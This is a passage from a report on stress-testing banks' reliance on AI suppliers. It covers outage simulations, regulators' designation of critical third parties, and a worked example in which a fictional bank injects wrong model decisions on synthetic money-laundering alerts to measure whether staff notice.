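The supplier does not have to change anything, its other customers are unaffected, and the bank can end the fault by restoring the gateway's settings. The bank should still check its contract, because a supplier might object to altered answers that appear under its name.

Simulating an overload is especially useful. One of the ten banks could block A and let only 300 of its 1,000 requests a minute through to B. It would then experience the shared failure without involving the other nine. Its staff would have to decide which transfers to screen first, perhaps starting with the largest, and what to do with the rest. But the bank has to get the 30% figure from a source other than the test. If it assumes that B can answer every request, the test won't show an overload.

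The method also misses other companies that use A. Suppose the bank buys its call-centre software from a firm that sends customers' questions to the same AI model. Those requests never pass through the bank's gateway, so the call centre works normally during the test. In a real outage, it would fail just as customers started calling about delayed transfers. The bank can ask its software suppliers which AI companies they depend on and block the products that use A, but it may not find them all.

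The method also does not show the bank whether supplier A would warn its customers promptly, give a realistic estimate of the repair time, or crash again when ten banks reconnected and sent a day's delayed requests. The method can imitate only faults that somebody has thought of, as Netflix discovered when its servers went missing from a directory.

### Sending trial requests to the backup together

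The banks could measure B's capacity directly without switching away from A. Starting at an agreed time, one bank would send invented requests to B, and another would join every five minutes. A would still screen every real transfer, so B's answers would not affect anyone's money.

In the example, B would keep up with three banks and begin to fall behind when the fourth joined. The organisers could stop as soon as B took twice as long as usual to answer, before its existing customers suffered much. B would have to agree to the test and would probably charge for the requests, but it would benefit from knowing how many customers it can serve.

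Such a test would not show how bank staff respond, because no service would fail. Each bank could study that by simulating a shortage at its own gateway, using the measured figure. Together, the two tests would show much of what a simultaneous failure at ten banks would, with far less risk to customers.

An authority would probably have to organise the shared part of the test, because the banks are competitors and may not want to reveal to each other how many transfers they process or which backup they have chosen. It could collect this information confidentially and tell each bank only when to start and stop.

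### Which suppliers the authorities oversee

Authorities in the EU and the UK can place a supplier under direct oversight if its failure would affect much of the financial sector. In the EU, the three European supervisory authorities decide together. According to ESMA, they consider the supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. The supplier can respond before they decide.

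In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, generally on regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports five more on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

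| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | 18 November 2025 | 13 July 2026 |
| Number by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud providers | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, among others | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Other suppliers | Business and data services, among others | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

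OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore on neither list. Google does develop leading AI models, and the large cloud companies also sell access to models made by others. But designation may not bring all of a company's AI services under oversight. In the UK, Wraight notes, it covers only specific services that matter to the whole sector.

EU officials expect this to change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight of suppliers under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining the regime, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later". Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that British MPs on the Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need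 to add specific AI firms as their use grows.

Designation would make it easier for authorities to ask A about its outages and recovery plans. It would not in itself require A to undergo a failure test. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

It might also miss B. On an ordinary day, few banks send B any requests, so it may look unimportant and easy to replace. B becomes critical to ten banks only when A fails. To find suppliers like B, authorities would have to ask banks both which companies they use now and which they plan to use in an emergency.

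## A worked example: an AI failure test in a bank's alert review

The example below tests whether a bank's staff would notice an AI model wrongly closing money-laundering alerts. It uses invented customers, as suggested earlier for loan applications. The bank and its figures are also fictional.

### How banks use AI to review alerts

Banks search customers' past payments for signs of money laundering. A simple rule might raise an alert for every cash deposit above €10,000. Staff then look for an innocent explanation. If they cannot reasonably rule out money laundering, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the national financial intelligence unit, which can pass it to the police.

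Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so some banks train a model on past alerts to predict which new ones matter. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes models that automatically close every alert scoring below a threshold. The bank's own teams check some of the closed alerts at random, and nobody investigates the rest.

*Developing a scoring model for managing money laundering transactions using machine learning* (Halford, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank's live use of a model to sort money laundering alerts. Before the bank introduced the model, staff reviewed every alert. By the end of the study, the model was setting aside 19% of alerts as low-risk and sending another 18% straight to the team that investigates cases in detail. The time taken to investigate and submit reports fell by 61%.

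Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), has written about this use of AI in more detail than most. Its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes a bank that closes low-risk alerts automatically, checks a sample of them and tracks the percentage that the model closed wrongly. The paper does not give the sample size.

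The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) asks banks to monitor their models in real time, run scenario tests every year and explain how they manage over-reliance on AI. Boards and senior managers remain responsible for the results. In The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), Raymond Chan, who heads the HKMA's anti-money-laundering work, warns that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused a problem. A test of whether staff catch the model's mistakes would fit these expectations, although the HKMA does not ask for deliberate errors in a live service.

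### Adding alerts about invented customers

The fictional bank's model sorts 2,000 alerts a day. It closes 1,200 and sends the other 800 to staff, who also recheck a random 5% of the closures, or 60 a day. Because the model closes 60% of alerts, this bank relies on its model far more than the bank that Halford and colleagues studied.

The control team wants to know whether staff would notice if the model began to close suspicious alerts. It proceeds as follows:

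1. It writes 80 synthetic alerts about invented customers whose payments look clearly suspicious.
2. It runs them privately through the correct model, which should send them all to staff. If the model closes some by itself, the bank has found a real weakness before the test begins.
3. It adds 20 of them to the live system each day, spread over working hours.
4. A small program between the model and the staff's software compares each alert's number with a list. If the number is on the list, the program changes the model's answer to "close". It leaves all other answers alone.
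5. Staff recheck their usual random 5% of closures.

The program also has to replace the model's risk score. Otherwise, a reviewer who saw a closed alert with a very high score would notice the contradiction without studying the customer's payments.

The control team adds the synthetic records after the stage where the bank's rules create alerts, so no money moves. It must also keep the synthetic alerts from displacing real ones in the recheck. If staff always recheck exactly 60 closures, a synthetic alert would take one of those places on an average day, so the team should quietly raise the number to 61.

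Banks already use invented records to test sanctions screening, which compares names with official lists of people whose assets they must freeze. Most banks in a review by the HKMA (2018) said it was hard to test how effective their screening was because they needed dummy data to do so. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that, in the regulator's own tests of firms' screening systems, 90% of alerts for names that matched the list exactly identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75% for names spelled slightly differently. These tests examined software, whereas the fictional bank wants to examine the people who check the software.

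### The chance that somebody notices

Each synthetic alert has a 95% chance of escaping the recheck. The chance that all 20 escape on the first day is 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance that all 60 escape over three days is 0.95^60, or 5%.

A recheck helps only if the reviewer recognises that the model was wrong. Suppose staff do so in 75% of the cases they recheck. The chance that they catch the error in any given synthetic alert is then 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, and the chance that they miss it is 0.9625. After three days and 60 alerts, the chance that nobody has noticed the error is 0.9625^60, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of noticing it, the bank needs 79 synthetic alerts, which takes four days at 20 a day.

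| Day | Synthetic alerts so far | Chance that staff recheck none | Chance that nobody notices, 5% recheck | Chance that nobody notices, 10% recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
| 2 | 40 | 13% | 22% | 4% |
| 3 | 60 | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 80 | 2% | 5% | Under 1% |

The bank's daily statistics would not help, because the synthetic alerts raise the share of closures only from 60% to 60.4%, and chance alone can move it by about two percentage points.

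The calculation treats each recheck as an independent chance to spot the error, which is too optimistic if the synthetic alerts all resemble one another. Suppose there is a 75% chance that staff understand the suspicious pattern and recognise it every time, and a 25% chance that they never do. The chance that the error is still unnoticed after three days would then be 28%, and further alerts could never bring it below 25%. The control team should therefore use several patterns.

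Even a reviewer who notices one wrong closure may reopen the alert without raising an alarm, since every model makes some mistakes. If the bank's policy is to investigate the model after two wrong closures, staff have only a 66% chance of noticing two within three days. Raising that chance to 95% would take 125 synthetic alerts, or just over six days.

### What the bank learns about its sampling rate

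The bank could calculate the effect of its random draw without a test, but it cannot calculate how often reviewers recognise a wrong closure, and it may assume a high figure. The Dutch Banking Association warns that staff often simplify their review of sampled alerts, for example by not contacting the customer. It also notes that samples tend to be small because analysts have little time.

If nobody notices any of the 80 synthetic alerts, the bank should doubt the figure of 75%. The chance of this result would be 5% if staff recognised 75% of the errors they saw, but 37% if they recognised only 25%. At the lower rate, the bank would need 239 synthetic alerts for a 95% chance that someone notices at least one.

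The test is too small to measure the recognition rate precisely. On average, staff would recheck only four of the 80 alerts. If they recognised three of those four, the true rate could be between about 20% and 99%. For a better estimate, the control team could place synthetic alerts directly among the rechecks over several months, as airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images. With 100 such alerts, a measured rate of 75% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

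By the same arithmetic, a real fault could go unnoticed for weeks. At a recognition rate of 75%, a model wrongly closes an average of 27 suspicious alerts before staff catch one. If the fault affected only two alerts a day, the bank would need 40 working days for a 95% chance of noticing it. In that time, 80 suspicious customers could have kept moving money. A recheck rate of 5% may therefore be enough to catch a sudden, large fault but not a small one.

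Doubling the rate to 10% would cut the number of synthetic alerts needed from 79 to 39. The added work depends on how long a recheck takes. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses an explicitly hypothetical figure of 20 minutes per alert. At that speed, 60 more rechecks a day would take 20 hours, which is more than three people's work.

A cheaper option is to choose half of the rechecks deliberately. Suppose 100 of the day's closures share a pattern that has often led to suspicious activity reports. If staff recheck 30 of those and 30 random closures, 12 synthetic alerts with that pattern would give them a 95% chance of noticing the fault. The random half is still necessary because a fault may affect customers whom nobody thought to watch.

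### Who knows and what the authority approves

A bank could probably run this test under its ordinary testing programme without asking for permission. But suppose an authority applied arrangements like those for attack tests.

The control team would include an engineer who can install the program, someone who can create convincing records, and the officer who decides which suspicious activity reports leave the bank. The reviewers, their managers, the engineers who monitor the model, and any outside supplier of the model would not know about the test.

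The authority would approve the scope, the hypothesis that staff will notice within four days, the design of the synthetic alerts, the program that changes the answers, the stopping conditions and the plan for removing the records. The test manager should ask how the bank arrived at 80 alerts. With only 20, there would be a 47% chance that the bank could not tell whether it had been unlucky or its staff had been careless.

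The authority would also need to know how the bank uses its model. In Hong Kong, banks with significant operations have already submitted plans for using AI in this work, and the HKMA (2026) expects them to report progress and new uses when asked. The HKMA's 2018 advice that testing should be independent also applies, since the engineers who built the model might unconsciously write alerts that make it look better than it is.

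### Keeping invented customers inside the bank

Once a reviewer reopens a synthetic alert, an investigator may call the customer. The control team therefore gives each invented customer a phone number that one of its members answers. If the investigator decides to file a report, the officer on the control team stops it before it reaches the financial intelligence unit, and the test still records the decision.

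The invented customers must deal only with other invented customers. Banks use network analysis to find links between accounts, so a payment from an invented customer to a real shop could lead an investigator to suspect the shop's owner. Hong Kong's banks share suspicions through a platform that the police operate, so the suspicion could spread to other banks. The test must also keep invented names off that platform.

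The control team stops the test immediately if:

- the program changes an answer about a real customer
- a synthetic record is about to leave the bank
- the model develops a real fault
- real alerts rise sharply, for example after a government announces new sanctions

The program can check the first condition itself by comparing every change with the list. Customers are no worse off on the fourth day than on the first, so the control team does not need the limit on wrong decisions that a test of live lending would require. Otherwise, the test ends after four days, or once staff have raised the alarm and someone has decided what to do about the model. If that person decides to switch it off, the control team steps in before the decision takes effect.

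### Removing the records and reporting the result

The control team records the synthetic alerts in a list kept outside the system that staff use. After the test, it deletes the alerts and the invented customers and corrects any statistics that included them. It must also deal with backups made during the test, as in an attack test.

The control team must also keep the synthetic alerts out of the training data for later models. The Dutch Banking Association suggests retraining a model periodically, for instance once a year. The 80 records would be a tiny share of a year's alerts, but most would train the model to make the same mistake of closing alerts that show a clearly suspicious pattern.

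The report to the authority would state how many synthetic alerts staff rechecked and recognised, how long the first recognition took, whether anyone linked the errors to the model, and what they did next. It would also list any record that escaped and the hours staff spent on invented customers.

The bank should tell the reviewers about the test but not grade them individually. There are about four rechecked alerts among the whole team, so a reviewer who missed one may have been the only person to see a difficult case.

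### Switching the model off

So far, the test shows whether staff notice a faulty model, but not whether they can do its work themselves. To find out, the bank could disable the model for a day and have staff clear all 2,000 alerts.

At the Rwandan paper's assumed 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, an analyst can clear 18 alerts a day. The fictional bank therefore employs 48 analysts to handle its usual 800 alerts and 60 rechecks a day. Without the model, it would need 111 analysts, and its 48 could clear 864 alerts a day, leaving 1,136 uncleared.

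Even this may be optimistic. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a live system that sent three analysts 302 alerts in a month, or about five per analyst each working day. At that pace, 2,000 alerts a day would require 400 analysts. These analysts may have had other duties, and the system had already removed many of the easy cases. But a language model also wrote explanations for the analysts, which they said made the work easier. A bank that switched off such a system would lose the explanations along with the scores.

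The queue can also make the reviews worse. The FCA describes analysts at a wholesale bank who, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped a mandatory step and missed links to a sanctioned shipowner. In another case, a retail bank had no effective backup when its sanctions screening system became unavailable, and thousands of payments queued unscreened.

Synthetic alerts no longer protect anyone in this stronger test, because the missing model affects every real alert. The bank has to rely on its power to halt the test, which is inadequate because switching the model back on stops the queue from growing but does not clear it. The restored model would close about 682 of the 1,136 waiting alerts and leave 454 for staff, who would also have to recheck 34 of the new closures. The analysts are already fully occupied, so they would have to work 10% longer each day for almost six working days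 to catch up.

During that week, some launderers would keep using their accounts. Delays of a few days are not unusual. The FCA found that more than a quarter of firms took three to five days to close alerts about customers' names. But a longer test could cause legal trouble. US banks must file a report within 30 calendar days of detecting facts that justify it, according to RegTech Analyst's *Smarter AML case review with ranked risk scoring*.

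The bank could make the halt effective again by keeping the model running but hiding its answers from staff. The control team could then see which waiting alerts the model rated most suspicious and move any that had waited too long to the front of the queue. The bank could also limit the test to two hours, which would leave about two days of overtime instead of six. A shorter test would be safer but less realistic, because staff would have less time to show how they cope with a long queue.

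### Whether staff could recognise the synthetic alerts

Synthetic alerts may look artificial. *TRACK* (2026), which describes a model for detecting money laundering, cautions that synthetic accounts may not reflect the noise and reporting delays of a working system. Invented customers who deal only with one another could be especially conspicuous. Researchers have published collections of synthetic alerts, such as SynthAML (mentioned in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026), but they built these to evaluate software, not to deceive an experienced reviewer.

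Recognisable alerts usually make staff seem more vigilant than they are, because a reviewer who spots something odd about a synthetic customer will probably look more closely. The bank therefore has good reason to worry if reviewers still miss the error, but it should be more cautious about the result if they catch it.

This reply fails if staff dismiss the strange records as corrupted data. The control team can check for that beforehand by mixing 50 synthetic alerts with 50 real ones and asking an investigator from outside the review team to tell them apart. Guessing would get about 50 right, so a score of 60 or more would suggest that the synthetic alerts contain giveaways. The team could then base the synthetic alerts on old, confirmed cases, changing the names, amounts and dates enough that nobody could identify the original customer.

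### Whether the bank could manage without the model

The other objection is that staff may notice a planted error and still be unable to do the model's work. The HKMA's *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024) explains that the AI's preliminary results replace several levels of assessment that staff used to carry out by hand. A bank that has stopped doing these assessments by hand may no longer have the people or the practice to resume them.

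The objection is correct, but the test with synthetic alerts is still useful. If nobody would notice a faulty model for 40 days, having 111 analysts instead of 48 would make little difference during those days.

The bank can also learn a good deal about its fallback without delaying a live alert. It could pay 12 analysts to spend a Saturday reviewing alerts from a past week by hand, with the model's answers hidden. If they cleared 216, the assumption of 20 minutes per alert would be about right. The bank could also compare their decisions with the original ones to see whether they had become careless to keep up.

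In this example, the fallback would fail because 48 people cannot do the work of 111. Disabling the model would only confirm this and disrupt real investigations. The bank should first prepare a simpler way to rank the alerts, such as putting large transfers and previously reported customers at the top, and try it on past alerts. Once that works, the bank could switch the model off for two hours to test whether staff can use the ranking under pressure.
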